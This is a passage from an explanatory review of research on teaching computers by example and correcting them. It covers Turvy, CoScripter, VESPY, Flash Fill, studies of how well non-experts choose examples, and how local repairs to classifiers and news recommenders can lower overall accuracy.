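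In one task, a participant named Kate wanted Turvy to copy each first author's surname into a heading. Turvy had no concept of a surname and could use only features such as punctuation, capital letters and italics. By the time it reached an entry by "van Lehn", it had learned to look for the word before the first comma or colon and to skip any initials, so it selected "Lehn". Kate stopped it, said she wanted the last two words in this case, and selected "van Lehn".

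Turvy then asked what was different about this entry. Kate was confused and explained that the two words made up the author's last name. This was true, but Turvy couldn't recognize names. The useful feature was the lowercase "v", because a lowercase word just before a surname is usually part of it. Turvy highlighted "van" and asked whether it should look for that exact word. Kate hesitated, then agreed that in this case it should.

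Kate had corrected the entry without being able to name the feature that mattered. The rule she accepted was also too narrow, because it would handle "van Lehn" but fail on "de Groot". The researcher knew lowercase was the better guess but had suggested matching the exact word to learn more about how people explain themselves. A real system could easily make the same poor guess by accident.

Even so, Maulsby found that proposing a guess was the best way to get information from users. They almost always replied with the correct feature, even when Turvy had not mentioned it. Open questions such as "What's different about this case?" often confused them, and so did requests to point. When Turvy pointed at a colon during the pilot to ask whether it mattered, people thought it was about to copy the colon by mistake. A specific guess probably helps because it shows users what kind of answer the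 system can use. But a user who can't think of a better answer may just agree with the guess, as Kate's case shows.

The secretaries were as good as the computer scientists at learning to describe text in Turvy's terms, such as "the word before a colon". This is one of the more encouraging results for non-experts, since it suggests they can learn a system's vocabulary by hearing it used. But Maulsby acknowledges that Turvy's human operator may have understood more than a program would have. Although participants found Turvy easy to teach, they all thought it would be foolhardy to leave it unsupervised.

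### Errors that users missed

One of Paynter's ten volunteers trusted the system without checking it. He was an inexperienced computer user in a hurry, and he did not understand Familiar's description of what it was about to do. He accepted a wrong prediction and created a program that uploaded the same file sixty times instead of each file once. He made the same mistake in the next round. Nothing about the finished task prompted him to look again, and he never found out about either mistake.

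Tessa Lau saw similar failures with CoScripter, a tool for recording tasks on websites. CoScripter turned a person's actions, such as a search for houses, into a list of steps in plain English that other people could read, edit and replay. The steps had no strict grammar, so the software had to guess what each one meant. One wrong guess in the middle usually made the rest of the script go wrong, but CoScripter still reported that it had finished successfully. Lau found that few users followed its progress closely enough to notice.

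Users of Sheepdog, a technical support system, worried about errors they couldn't foresee. Sheepdog combined recordings of experts repairing network settings on Windows laptops into one procedure meant to work whatever state a laptop was in. It stored the procedure as a statistical model that people couldn't read, so they could only see what it would do by running it. The system administrators it was designed for feared that a procedure they sent to a client might wipe the client's hard disk. Lau points out that 99% accuracy is not reassuring if the other 1% could be destructive. Non-experts would have been even less able than these administrators to anticipate the damage.

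Correcting these systems also took a lot of work. An administrator who found a mistake in Sheepdog had to record another repair and retrain the model on all the recordings. SMARTedit users wanted to change a learned step directly, for example by setting the font size to 12, but had to give more demonstrations instead. The steps SMARTedit displayed were also hard to understand, such as "Set the CharWeight to 1" for "make the text bold".

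Lau worked on all three systems, so she knew them well and had wanted them to succeed. She bases her criticism on user studies and informal feedback and gives no counts. Her review is good evidence that these failures happened, but it can't show how common they were.

She also found that people often judged automation not worth the trouble. SMARTedit was originally a separate text editor, and users felt they could make a quick edit by hand faster than they could switch programs. Some CoScripter users complained that finding the right script took longer than doing the task themselves.

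### Where teaching by example saved time

Teaching by example can be much faster than choosing each operation by hand when a task has several steps. *Toward Symbiotic Human-AI Interaction Focusing on Programming by Example* (Lee, 2017) tested VESPY, a visual tool for customizing web pages. Users build a program from blocks on a grid, each holding a list of values. In one version, participants chose each operation from a panel and set its details. In the other, they typed the values they wanted in a block, and VESPY suggested operations that would produce them.

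Lee recruited 16 amateur programmers. Each knew at least one programming language, but none had written a program longer than 500 lines or one for commercial use. They solved variations of the same 13 problems with both versions, and half started with each version. Participants were significantly faster by example on all six problems that needed more than one operation.

| Problem | Operations needed | Average seconds, choosing operations | Average seconds, giving examples |
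|---|---|---|---|
| Get the text from inside several page elements | 2 | 64 | 28 |
| Find the path from one set of page elements to another | 3 | 109 | 57 |
| Pick out texts that contain "apple" | 2 | 54 | 19 |
| Pick out even numbers | 2 | 54 | 18 |
| Pick out page elements that contain a keyword | 4 | 112 | 55 |
| Attach an element to several items on a page | 2 | 64 | 25 |

The even-number problem shows why choosing operations could take longer than giving examples. People choosing operations had to test each number in the list 1, 2, 3, 4 and then filter the list by the results, while people giving examples could type "2, 4" and let VESPY work out the steps in between. The seven problems that needed only one operation usually showed no clear difference in time between the two methods. Adding two lists of numbers took 17 seconds by example and 13 seconds by choosing the operation, while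 sorting a list was faster by example. One participant asked why he should type out correct answers when he could program the task easily.

Participants had help in reaching these times. Whenever they were stuck for more than 20 seconds, the researcher beside them gave a hint, such as a reminder to confirm one of VESPY's suggestions. When Lee later ran an online study without a researcher present, most people who started it did not finish. The lists in the VESPY problems were also short enough for participants to type the whole answer and see at once whether it was right. One participant said he would rather choose operations himself for a larger data set, because the system might generate an incorrect solution.

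*Programming by Example* (Santolucito, Goldman and colleagues, 2018) found a similar gap between speed and confidence among IT professionals. Twenty-seven participants did three file-handling tasks with StriSynth, which writes short scripts from examples, and with PowerShell, an established scripting language. To turn file names into web links with StriSynth, for instance, a user types one file name and the link it should become, then enters a command to generalize. Participants were faster with StriSynth overall. The difference was statistically significant for moving image files and printing PDFs, but not for extracting file names from a listing. The ten who had never used PowerShell gained the most.

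Yet the participants rated PowerShell as more helpful for all three tasks. They had not seen their times when they rated the tools, and the researchers gave both tools made-up names so that people would not favor the researchers' own. Santolucito and colleagues did not define "helpful" or ask which tool the participants would choose for their own work. They suggest that people may have wrongly thought PowerShell was faster, or may have missed familiar features such as variables and loops. The ratings could also reflect the worry that Lee's participant expressed. Someone who gives an example has to trust or test the result, because they don't know which operations it contains as they would if they had written a script.

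Lau wrote in 2008 that no programming-by-demonstration technology had achieved widespread adoption. Five years later, Microsoft added Flash Fill to Excel, which brought programming by example to people who had never heard of it. Flash Fill avoids several of the problems Lau described. Users type an example in the column where they want the answers, so they don't have to switch programs or start a recording. They can correct a wrong answer by typing the right one, without reading any code. Mistakes affect only the cells being filled and leave the original data unchanged.

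Microsoft considered Flash Fill good enough to include in Excel, a mass-market product, but its inclusion doesn't show how often users get the result they want or overlook a wrong row. John Walkenbach warned about users who check only a few cells, a habit that Cypher and Paynter also saw in some of their participants.

### What the successful systems had in common

The systems that worked well attempted only a narrow range of tasks. Cypher attributed part of Eager's success to this. Eager didn't handle steps that depended on a condition or tasks that needed the user to make some of the decisions, such as deleting the names of people who were no longer friends. Excluding these reduced the number of patterns that could fit a user's actions. Flash Fill, VESPY and StriSynth likewise chose from limited sets of operations.

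This approach excludes much of what people want to automate. Paynter collected 17 repetitive tasks from interviews, research papers and other sources, then worked out on paper which ones Familiar could do with the Macintosh software of the time. It could do five, and could have done two more with better support from other software. The other ten needed improvements to Familiar itself.

Users also couldn't tell what the systems were unable to do. One of Paynter's participants, filling in a calendar, showed Familiar how to copy the seven weekday names as a single block. The participant expected Familiar to split the block when a month ended partway through a week, but it had no way of doing so. To a person, splitting the block is an obvious part of making a calendar, so nothing in the demonstration would have suggested that it was a different kind of task from copying it.

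The successful systems also made their results easy to see. VESPY users could see the whole answer, and Flash Fill users can compare each result with the cell beside it. CoScripter users got a message when the script finished, but it didn't show whether the script had done the right thing. The volunteer with the sixty uploads could have found his mistake in the list of files on the server, but he had to think of checking there.

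The librarian who wants to stop an assistant from giving dosing advice has neither advantage. Patrons can ask about anything, so the range of cases is wide, and she will see the results of her correction only if she looks at other people's conversations.

### Recording a workflow for an AI agent

Current AI agents can attempt a much wider range of tasks than these older systems. Macro recorders, which replay a user's clicks, could fail because a dialog box had moved a few pixels. Vaughan explains that OpenAI's Record & Replay avoids this problem because the skill it writes describes the logic of the task, not where the user clicked. OpenAI called this an "inspectable, editable skill" in an announcement reproduced by Times of AI. Such a skill would answer two of Lau's complaints, since users could read what the system had learned and change it without giving another demonstration.

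OpenAI still recommends tasks much like the ones that suited earlier systems. It tells users to pick a workflow they already know how to complete, and says the feature works best when the steps are stable and the criteria for success are clear. Filing an expense claim fits this description, unlike deciding which library questions deserve a medical answer.

Anthropic offers recording in the web browser as well. According to its *Getting started with Claude in Chrome*, a user clicks a record icon, performs the steps, stops the recording and saves the workflow as a shortcut. *Simplify your browsing experience with Claude for Chrome* explains that typing a slash brings up the saved shortcuts, and advises people to do some things themselves, including quick one-time tasks and highly subjective decisions. *Get started with Claude in Chrome* warns that letting Claude act on websites is "still risky",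 even with Anthropic's safety classifiers (programs that screen for dangerous content or actions).

The companies' instructions explain how to use these features but don't show how well people use them. The older studies suggest measuring how many users read a skill before running it, how often the agent departs from what they meant, and how many notice when it does.

Making the skill readable will probably not be enough for users to catch its mistakes. CoScripter's scripts were also in plain English and easy to edit, but users still missed the ones that went wrong, because the mistakes arose when the software interpreted a step on a particular web page. A modern language model should interpret vague steps correctly far more often than CoScripter did. But a user who reads "attach the receipt" in an expense skill still has to open the finished claim to check that the agent attached the right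 one.

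## How good are the examples that non-experts choose?

Better examples could have prevented some of the wrong guesses that users overlooked, but choosing good examples is difficult. Lee, Casey Dugan and Benjamin Bederson studied how well people choose them without a researcher present. They recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid for small online jobs. Of the 161 people who began, 137 finished six short tutorials and went on to the five main tasks, but only 30 finished the study. Most of those 30 knew nothing about programming (57%) or knew only basic concepts (27%).

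### Seven kinds of mistake

Participants taught the computer by filling in a table. Each column held one example, and the rows held the steps from input to output. In one task, the computer had to learn to pick out words longer than two letters, and the starting example turned "be, are, I, some" into "are, some". Because the system could learn only one small operation per row, participants had to add a row with the length of each word (2, 3, 1, 4) and another that marked which words to keep (F, T, F, T). When they pressed "Teach Computer", the system searched for a program that would produce each row.

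Lee reviewed all 150 results, from 30 participants who each did five tasks, and sorted the mistakes into seven kinds. The table lists a mistake as unresolved if it remained when the participant gave up on the task.

| Kind of mistake | Times found | Unresolved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing steps | 92 | 30 | Marking which words to keep without first giving their lengths |
| Ambiguous cases | 29 | 11 | Teaching "sort" with a single pair of numbers, which also fits "reverse" |
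| Inconsistent or unsupported values | 28 | 8 | Typing "FTFT" without commas |
| Unnecessary steps | 15 | 5 | Adding a row that contains only "4" to a task about divisibility by 4 |
| Describing with a formula | 11 | 7 | Typing "Input+1" where the system needed a number |
| Inconsistent program | 3 | 2 | Teaching a valid program that does the wrong arithmetic |
| Empty cases | 2 | 0 | Leaving the last column blank |

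These counts add up to 180, but Lee gives the total as 246. The unresolved mistakes add up to 63, which is 25.6% of 246, the share Lee reports, so the 66 unlisted mistakes were probably ones that participants fixed. Within the missing steps, the subtypes contain 37 unresolved mistakes, not 30. These discrepancies make the exact shares unreliable, but missing steps would still be the most common kind unless nearly all of the 66 unlisted mistakes belonged to a single other category.

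Ambiguity caused trouble in a task about divisibility. Participants had to teach the computer to keep only numbers not divisible by 4, but the starting example, which turned "1, 4, 5" into "1, 5", fits "not divisible by 2" equally well.

| Number | "Not divisible by 4" (intended) | "Not divisible by 2" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keep | Keep |
| 4 | Drop | Drop |
| 5 | Keep | Keep |
| 2 | Keep | Drop |

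Adding a 2, 6 or 10 distinguishes the two rules, but adding more odd numbers or multiples of 4 does not. Eight participants needed several attempts to find such a number, and three of them gave up. The model solution in Lee's thesis also contains a mistake. It gives "4" as the output for the input "2, 4", but the first example drops the 4 and the rule requires keeping the 2.

Many of the missing steps resulted from the limits of this system. A current language model doesn't need a row of word lengths to understand "longer than two letters", so mistakes of that kind should be much rarer today. Ambiguous examples are a more lasting problem because they lack information that any learner would need. Unlike someone correcting a chatbot, Lee's participants could see how many programs fitted each row, so they knew the examples were still ambiguous if the number was above one.

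### Did explaining the failure help?

Some participants saw only the number of programs found. Others also got advice based on what they had typed. For example, if they seemed to be filtering a list without marking which items to keep, a message told them to add a row of T's and F's. The group that got advice did better on all five tasks.

| Task | Success with number only | Success with advice |
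|---|---|---|
| Calculate (input + 1) × (input − 1) | 53% | 87% |
| Sort numbers | 67% | 100% |
| Find words longer than two letters | 27% | 93% |
| Find numbers not divisible by 4 | 53% | 93% |
| Extract prices of cars made in 2014 or later | 27% | 67% |

The percentages are consistent with 15 people in each group, which would mean that 14 people succeeded with advice (93%) and four without it (27%). People who got advice also needed fewer attempts, averaging about five on the word-length task compared with 18 for the other group.

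The dropout rate makes it hard to know how much of this gain came from the advice. More than three-quarters of the people who started the main tasks left before the end, and Lee kept no logs of what they did. The comparison understates the benefit if struggling participants were more likely to quit when they got no advice, and overstates it if the longer messages drove some of them away. Participants could give up on a task after at least three minutes and eight failed attempts and move on to the next, so the 107 who left passed up the $3 payment even though they could have earned it without solving every task.

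Lee then ran a second experiment that recorded dropouts and paid people in stages. It had 133 participants, about 31% of whom finished, and used 12 rules to detect mistakes and generate advice. This time, advice made no statistically significant difference to how far people got or how many tasks they completed. Changes to the design might explain this. Participants had to click on a message to read the advice, which they did only 37% of the time, and even those without advice could now choose from a list of programs that fitted their examples. Lee also suspected that the busier screen overloaded people. The first result is promising, but the second is a good reason not to expect gains as large as the first experiment's (27% to 93%) elsewhere.

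### Many examples, little information

Hocquette and colleagues tested people's examples separately from any teaching interface. They asked 39 people, 14 without a computer science background and 25 with one, to teach six rules about lists of numbers. Participants read each rule in words and wrote up to ten examples, using as few as they thought necessary. They got no feedback and never saw what a computer learned from their examples.

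The researchers then trained five systems separately on each person's examples. Three were logic-based program learners, one was a Bayesian system designed to learn as people do, and one was a small version of DeepSeek-Coder-V2, a language model for writing code. They tested each learned program on 2,000 new cases, where guessing would score 50%, and counted only the best of each person's five scores. This favored the teachers, because a real user would have one system and wouldn't know which of the five would do best.

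| Rule | Average accuracy, no computer science background | Average accuracy, computer science background |
|---|---|---|
| Return the last element | 89% | 93% |
| Count the elements | 100% | 94% |
| Add a number to the end | 95% | 95% |
| Return the largest element | 96% | 79% |
| Remove the first k elements | 92% | 66% |
| Decide whether the list is sorted | 85% | 74% |

For comparison, a postgraduate researcher who specialized in such systems wrote one set of examples for each of the six rules. Every set led to 100% accuracy, so the rules could be taught by example.

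Most people's examples led to either 100% or 50% accuracy, a split that the averages don't show. "Sorted" was harder and had more results in between. None of the 14 people without a computer science background taught it perfectly, although seven reached at least 90%. Of the 25 with that background, three taught it perfectly and ten reached at least 90%.

The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant for any rule, including "sorted" (85% and 74%). The study found no evidence that training in computer science helps, though with groups this small it could easily have missed a real difference. In Lee's second experiment, people with more programming expertise got further, but the correlation was weak (0.18), and participants also had to learn an unfamiliar interface.

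Some participants taught the wrong rule. Eleven sets of examples each repeated one error throughout, such as returning the first k elements when the task was to remove them. These errors explain only part of the shortfall. After Hocquette and colleagues removed the faulty examples, the average for "sorted" was 84% for people without a computer science background and still 74% for the others.

The participants gave more examples than the specialist for every rule, so they did not lack effort. To teach "return the largest element", they wrote between six and seven examples on average, while the specialist wrote three. But at least three-quarters of the participants' lists for this rule had fewer than seven elements, whereas the specialist used an empty list, a list of 12 elements and a list of 14.

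Short, tidy lists fit too many rules at once. Suppose someone teaches "return the largest element" by showing that [1,2,3,4,5] gives 5. Because 5 is also the last element and the number of elements, this example fits three of the six rules in the study. The list [40,7,93,12], which gives 93, fits only the intended rule. Longer lists don't help if the teacher always counts upward, but they do help if the order is random, because the largest of 12 different numbers has only a one in 12 chance of coming last, compared with one in three for a list of three.

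Small numbers create coincidences in a similar way. In the examples for "sorted", three-quarters of the numbers from people with a computer science background were below 9, while half of the specialist's were between 8 and 43. When nearly every list uses the same few small numbers, the sorted lists are more likely to all share some irrelevant feature, such as the low first element that misled a system in the earlier example.

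The examples also lacked difficult cases. One participant's two unsorted lists were [5,4,3,2,1] and [1,0,0,0,0], which a system could identify as unsorted by comparing only the first two elements. A fully reversed list is the obvious example of "not sorted" to a person, but a list with one number out of place near the end would have taught the system more.

Random examples sometimes did better than the participants' examples. Hocquette and colleagues compared each group's examples with random ones after two, three and ten examples, and the participants' did significantly worse in three of the six comparisons. With two examples, the computer scientists' lists did worse even than random lists about as long as the ones participants wrote. The shortness of the participants' lists therefore can't fully explain the result, and their tidiness probably matters too.

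This study tested unaided teaching, so it can't show how people would do if they saw the system's mistakes and could respond with more examples. Its one specialist knew how the learning systems worked, while participants knew only that they were teaching "a computer". The specialist's success shows that good sets of examples exist, but not how often other specialists would find them. The only language model tested was small and had to infer each rule from examples alone. A larger one would probably recognize "sorted" even from poor examples, and a user could type the word instead. How participants chose examples would matter more for a rule with no familiar name, such as a library's local policy.

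### Clear cases and borderline cases

People also tend to choose obvious examples when they teach categories of everyday things. *How Do Humans Teach* (Khan, Zhu and Mutlu, 2011) describes a study in which 31 people were asked to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Participants first arranged photographs of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and labeled each one "graspable" or "not graspable". They then held up photographs for the robot and told it the labels, using as few photographs as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze but did not learn anything.

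If the robot already had each object's position on the ruler, it would need only two examples, the last object that is too big to grasp and the first one that isn't. Nobody started near that boundary. Twenty people started with the most graspable object available and six with the least graspable. Most said they did this because they wanted to begin with clear cases. The average person used about eight examples.

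Khan and colleagues show mathematically that this can be sensible if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. A photograph also shows an object's color, shape and many other things. Suppose the learner considers one feature at a time and picks at random among all the cutoffs that fit the examples. Put graspability on a scale from 0 to 1 with the true cutoff at 1/2, and let the teacher show one graspable object at position a and one ungraspable object at position b. If c is the total difference between the two objects on all the irrelevant features, the learner's expected error is

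[(a − 1/2)² + (1/2 − b)² + c] / [2(a − b + c)]

When there are no irrelevant features, c is 0. Two objects right beside the cutoff then bring the error close to zero, while two at the extremes leave it at 25%. If there are nine irrelevant features and the objects differ by an average of 1/3 on each, c is 3. The borderline pair now gives an error of about 50%, no better than guessing, because the objects differ in nearly everything except graspability. The extreme pair, the kind people chose, does slightly better, with an error of 44%.

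A language model is more like this second learner, because the librarian's edits have many features that might matter. It is therefore reasonable for her to start with a flagrant case of dosing advice. She would still need to add borderline cases later, since flagrant ones can't show where the boundary is.

Three of the 31 participants showed the robot only graspable objects. All three were among the 16 people who could explain their choices in ordinary language, and Khan and colleagues suggest that they saw no need for counterexamples because they thought they had already described the rule. Three is a very small number, but the same thing could happen with current AI products that let people talk while they demonstrate, since a spoken explanation may make a teacher feel that the examples are complete when they are not.

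According to research summarized in *Pedagogical learning* (Ouyang and Frank, 2017), examples chosen to teach work best when the learner knows that someone chose them for that purpose, as in the number game.

### What instruction in teaching achieved

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested whether instructions could change which examples people choose. In their main experiment, 160 online workers taught a simulated robot to recognize a type of cartoon face. For example, an "angry" face had a certain brow and a downturned mouth, but its other features could vary. Participants set each feature and submitted the face as an example. The software highlighted the features that mattered and supplied the correct label. Participants could test the robot at any time.

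Half the participants received only encouragement to teach well. The other half followed a procedure for eliminating every wrong rule with as few examples as possible:

1. Show one angry face.
2. Change every feature that doesn't matter and show the result, which is still an angry face.
3. Change one feature that does matter and show the result, which is no longer angry.
4. Change that feature back, then repeat step 3 for each of the other features that matter.

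The second face shows that none of the changed features matter. Each later face differs from an angry one in a single feature, which shows that this feature matters. Four examples are enough to teach "angry face", no matter how many irrelevant features there are.

Without the procedure, 17 of 80 people gave enough examples to leave the intended rule as the only one that fit. With it, 41 of 80 did, a large gain, but nearly half still left more than one possible rule. At the point where a perfect teacher would have finished, average accuracy was 39% without the procedure and 82% with it. These scores are strict because the robot answered "Not sure" unless every rule that still fit the examples gave the same answer.

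At least 40 of the 80 instructed teachers also made mistakes without realizing it, since 57 reported no problems with the procedure but only 17 followed it perfectly. Most of the trouble came in the later steps, where participants had to remember the original face and which features they had already changed. Cakmak and Thomaz suggest that software could store the earlier examples or ask about each feature, which would leave people with the two steps they found easiest.

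In a second experiment, 40 people read simpler advice: their angry faces should differ from one another as much as possible, and their other faces should be almost angry. They taught better than people without advice but not as well as people given the full procedure, partly because they didn't know how many faces to show or when to stop.

Advice about borderline cases works only if the teacher and the learner agree on what is borderline. In another of their experiments, people taught a system to tell photographs of polar bears from those of other animals. They knew that it compared colors. Those advised to choose confusing examples often picked other animals in the snow, which were useful because the backgrounds matched. But they also picked a panda that looks like a polar bear to a person but whose colors were not a close match. The advice helped early on, but by the end both groups had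 taught the system almost perfectly, since there were only 50 photographs to choose from.

Following this approach, the librarian would remove doses from two very different replies, such as one about ibuprofen for an adult and one about worming tablets for a cat. She would also approve a reply that comes close to dosing advice without giving any, such as one directing a patron to a book on children's medicines. She would still have to guess which differences the assistant treats as important, with less information than the people who knew that their system compared colors.

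### Teaching a robot at home

Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks that took less than an hour. The study described in *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) should be more realistic. The researchers plan to have people who care for older adults teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms. The participants will include nurses, therapists, relatives and neighbors, all without experience in robotics or computer science. They will work in a house that Georgia Tech uses for research, with automated help but no live feedback from a robotics expert.

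One group will make three visits. On the first, its members will practice breaking tasks into skills and watch videos of how an expert does it. On the second, they will teach assigned tasks and get automated feedback, including a chance to watch the robot try what it has learned. On the third, they will choose tasks of their own. The other group will skip the first visit, so the researchers can test whether the training helps beyond the feedback alone. They will also compare how well participants think the robot performs with how well it actually does. Moorman and colleagues have so far published only the study's design, not results.

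A small laboratory study from the same year shows what can go wrong even before a robot has to generalize. Vanc, Behrens and colleagues (2026), in *How Should We Teach Robots?*, had eight people demonstrate three tasks to a robot arm by guiding it by hand, with a joystick or with hand gestures. Most were new to guiding a robot by hand or with gestures. The robot then repeated each recorded demonstration under the same conditions.

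| Task | Success, guiding by hand | Success, joystick | Success, gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a peg in a bowl | 88% | 99% | 93% |
| Touch a point with a probe, then put the probe in a bowl | 83% | 80% | 72% |
| Wrap a cable | 58% | 53% | 49% |

The participants usually understood the goal. Most failures came from how they handled the objects, such as a grip that slipped, but some demonstrations left out the final step of putting an object down. Guiding the arm by hand was also faster, at about 24 seconds for the cable compared with more than a minute for the other methods. A nurse who knows exactly how to help a patient may therefore give a poor demonstration because the arm is hard to control. Success rates would probably be lower in a home, where objects move and the robot would have to adapt what it had learned.

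### When the teacher's own rule changes

In the list and face experiments, the researchers told participants exactly what to teach, and the goal stayed the same throughout. Outside the laboratory, people often work out what they want while judging examples. Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, call this concept evolution. Someone labeling web pages as "about travel" may not consider whether a page about airline shares counts until they see one. If their answer changes what they mean by "travel", some of their earlier labels may now be wrong.

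In five experiments, Kulesza and colleagues tested tools that helped people organize items and refine their definition of a category as they labeled. People labeled more consistently with these tools than with ordinary labeling, which suggests that some inconsistency arises because people lose track of earlier decisions. However, people can still label consistently but wrongly if they settle on a poor definition early and keep to it.

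People who judge the output of language models have the same difficulty. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that helps people develop automatic checks for a model's answers. Users graded a sample of answers, and the tool chose the checks that best matched their grades. The researchers noticed a circular problem, which they call criteria drift. People need criteria to grade answers, but they discover some of their criteria only by grading. Some criteria seemed to depend on the particular answers a person had seen, so asking people to write down every requirement in advance would not have solved the problem.

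This could easily happen to the librarian. After removing the ibuprofen doses, she might read a reply that quotes a dose, with a page number, from a medical handbook on the library's shelves. She approves the reply because helping patrons find and read such books is part of her job. Her rule is now "give no dosing advice unless it quotes a book in our collection". If one of the ibuprofen replies had quoted the same handbook, her earlier edit would contradict her new rule. A system that learns by strict elimination could be left with no rule that fits both decisions, while one that tolerates some inconsistency might blend two policies that she never held at the same time.

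Changing her mind is not necessarily a mistake, since seeing the handbook reply may have improved her policy. But it complicates measuring whether a system learned the "intended" rule, because the rule she intended on Monday may differ from the one she would endorse on Friday.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) reports that even expert researchers' evaluations of scientific ideas changed between two rounds of rating. Each participant rated one idea in both rounds, and 63 different ideas were repeated across the study. This design can detect a shift across the whole group, but one repeated idea per person is little evidence of how much an individual's ratings normally vary. The study also couldn't rule out that people rated an idea differently because they had seen it before, and two rounds are too few to show whether criteria eventually settle.

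Researchers who collect labels from people usually measure whether different people agree. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) argue in *Consistency is Key* that researchers should also check whether the same person labels the same item the same way at different times. Without this check, a disagreement between two librarians could mean that they hold different policies, or only that one of them answers inconsistently over time.

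What to do with older examples depends on why they conflict with newer ones. If the librarian is occasionally careless, her old and new edits are equally trustworthy, and more of both will help the system average out her slips. If she has changed her policy, more of the old edits will make the system worse, and she needs to revise or remove them. Two contradictory edits look the same in either case, so the system would have to ask her which one she stands by.

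## What goes wrong when people correct a system that already works?

A librarian can make a working assistant worse by correcting it, even if she knows exactly what she wants. Unlike someone teaching a system from scratch, she can break behavior that was already good. She usually starts from one bad reply and changes an instruction or adds an example until that reply is right, but the change also applies to every later question.

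### The arithmetic of a local repair

Suppose the library uses a classifier, a program that sorts items into categories, to spot requests for dosing advice so that the assistant can decline them. Out of 1,010 questions, it sorts 1,000 correctly and misses ten requests for dosing advice. The librarian sees those ten and writes a new rule that catches eight of them. The rule also wrongly flags 3% of the 1,000 questions that the classifier had sorted correctly, so the assistant now refuses 30 patrons it should have helped.

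| | Errors before the new rule | Errors after it |
|---|---|---|
| The 10 questions she saw go wrong | 10 | 2 |
| The 1,000 questions that were right | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 10 | 32 |

The person correcting the system sees that her rule fixed 80% of the errors in front of her, but overall accuracy has fallen from 99.0% to 96.8%. The rule would have improved accuracy only if it had introduced fewer than eight new errors across the 1,000 cases.

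In general, suppose a system is right in a share p of cases, and a correction fixes a share r of the errors and breaks a share d of the cases that were right. The number of errors falls only if

r × (1 − p) > d × p

With r at 80% and d at 3%, this holds only when p is below about 96%. The same rule that makes the library's classifier worse would improve one that was right 70% of the time, removing 240 errors and adding 21 for every 1,000 questions.

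A quick check would often miss the damage. If the librarian rechecked 20 of the 1,000 questions at random, she would have a 54% chance of finding none of the 30 new errors. With 100 questions, the chance would fall to about 4%. These odds assume a random sample, but people who have just repaired something tend to recheck what they repaired.

Counting errors also gives them all equal weight. The rule leads to eight fewer answers that give out a dose and 30 more refusals of harmless questions. It is worth having if the librarian thinks giving out a dose is at least four times as bad as refusing a harmless question, but she has to know about the extra refusals to make that judgment.

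### Editing a news profile

These figures are invented, but researchers have measured the effects of real corrections. In *Open User Profiles for Adaptive News Systems*, Ahn, Brusilovsky and colleagues (2007) let people edit what a news recommender, YourNews, had learned about them. For each news topic, YourNews kept a profile of the 100 highest-weighted words in the articles a user had opened. It ranked new articles by how closely their words matched the profile. Users could see the profile, remove a word with one click or add their own, and the ranking changed immediately.

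Ten graduate students acted as analysts gathering news for a report. Each covered two topics, school security and food contamination, in two sessions about ten days apart in news time. They used the editable profile for one topic and, for the other, a version that learned from their reading in the same way but hid the profile. Ahn and colleagues expected editing to help because users would see the effect of each change and learn from their mistakes.

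The version without editing did better. In the second session, more than 90% of its top recommendations were relevant, significantly more than in the editable version. Of the articles students picked for their reports, 87% were relevant without editing, compared with 75% with it. Students also covered more of the main events without editing: 75% compared with 60% for food contamination, and 78% compared with 71% for school security.

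The next table shows what each of the ten people did with the editable profile and how many of the top 20 recommendations were relevant on average.

| Topic | Words added | Words removed | Relevant recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| School security | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| School security | 0 | 0 | 94% |
| School security | 2 | 1 | 90% |
| School security | 3 | 4 | 84% |
| School security | 1 | 15 | 30% |
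| Food contamination | 3 | 0 | 75% |
| Food contamination | 1 | 4 | 52% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 67% |
| Food contamination | 6 | 0 | 61% |
| Food contamination | 4 | 5 | 61% |

People who edited more generally got worse recommendations, and removing words seemed to do more damage than adding them. Ahn and colleagues estimate that a removal did about four times as much harm as an addition, because that weighting fitted the data best. This estimate is little better than a guess, since there were only five people per topic. It is also unclear whether editing made the recommendations worse, because people with poor recommendations have more reason to edit. The comparison between the two versions is firmer evidence because the researchers randomly assigned which version each person used for each topic, but it included only ten people.

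Seeing the results immediately did not protect users, and Ahn and colleagues suggest that they could not tell good recommendations from bad ones. Although the editable version's ranking was worse, the students used it about as much as the other version's in the second session. They also rated their experience with the editable version slightly higher, but that difference could easily be chance.

YourNews also kept recommending stories that students had already read, and Ahn and colleagues think some students removed words to push these down. The profile had no way to exclude only the stories a student had already read. A student tired of old stories about contaminated spinach could remove "spinach", but this would also push down new stories about the outbreak. Someone who can change only one setting is likely to use it for every complaint, including those it can't fix.

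In *NewsMe*, Wongchokprasitti and Brusilovsky studied a second news system with editable profiles and also concluded that users should edit their profiles with caution. The two studies are not fully independent, because Brusilovsky worked on both at the same university.

### Tuning a classifier word by word

The news readers had no score showing whether an edit had helped. Wu, Weld and Heer (2019), in *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, gave people a score after every change, and the score misled them. A local decision, in this paper, is one that a person makes without considering all the relevant information, such as fixing the error on the screen without looking at the rest of the system.

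The 25 participants had taken a machine learning course or built machine learning models. Each person got a classifier that judged whether a movie review was positive or negative. It had learned from 400 reviews and used about 6,460 words and short phrases as clues. Participants saw 56 of the most informative words one at a time and chose whether the classifier should keep each one. They could see the classifier's score with the word and its score without it. The classifier retrained each time a participant removed a word.

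The scores were F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision with recall. For positive reviews, precision is the share of reviews the classifier labels positive that really are positive, and recall is the share of positive reviews that it finds. The scores on screen were computed on 100 reviews. At the end, Wu and colleagues tested every classifier on 2,500 other reviews that participants had never used.

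| | Average F1 before editing | Average F1 after editing |
|---|---|---|
| The 100 reviews behind the scores on screen | 0.767 | 0.807 |
| 2,500 other reviews | 0.774 | 0.763 |

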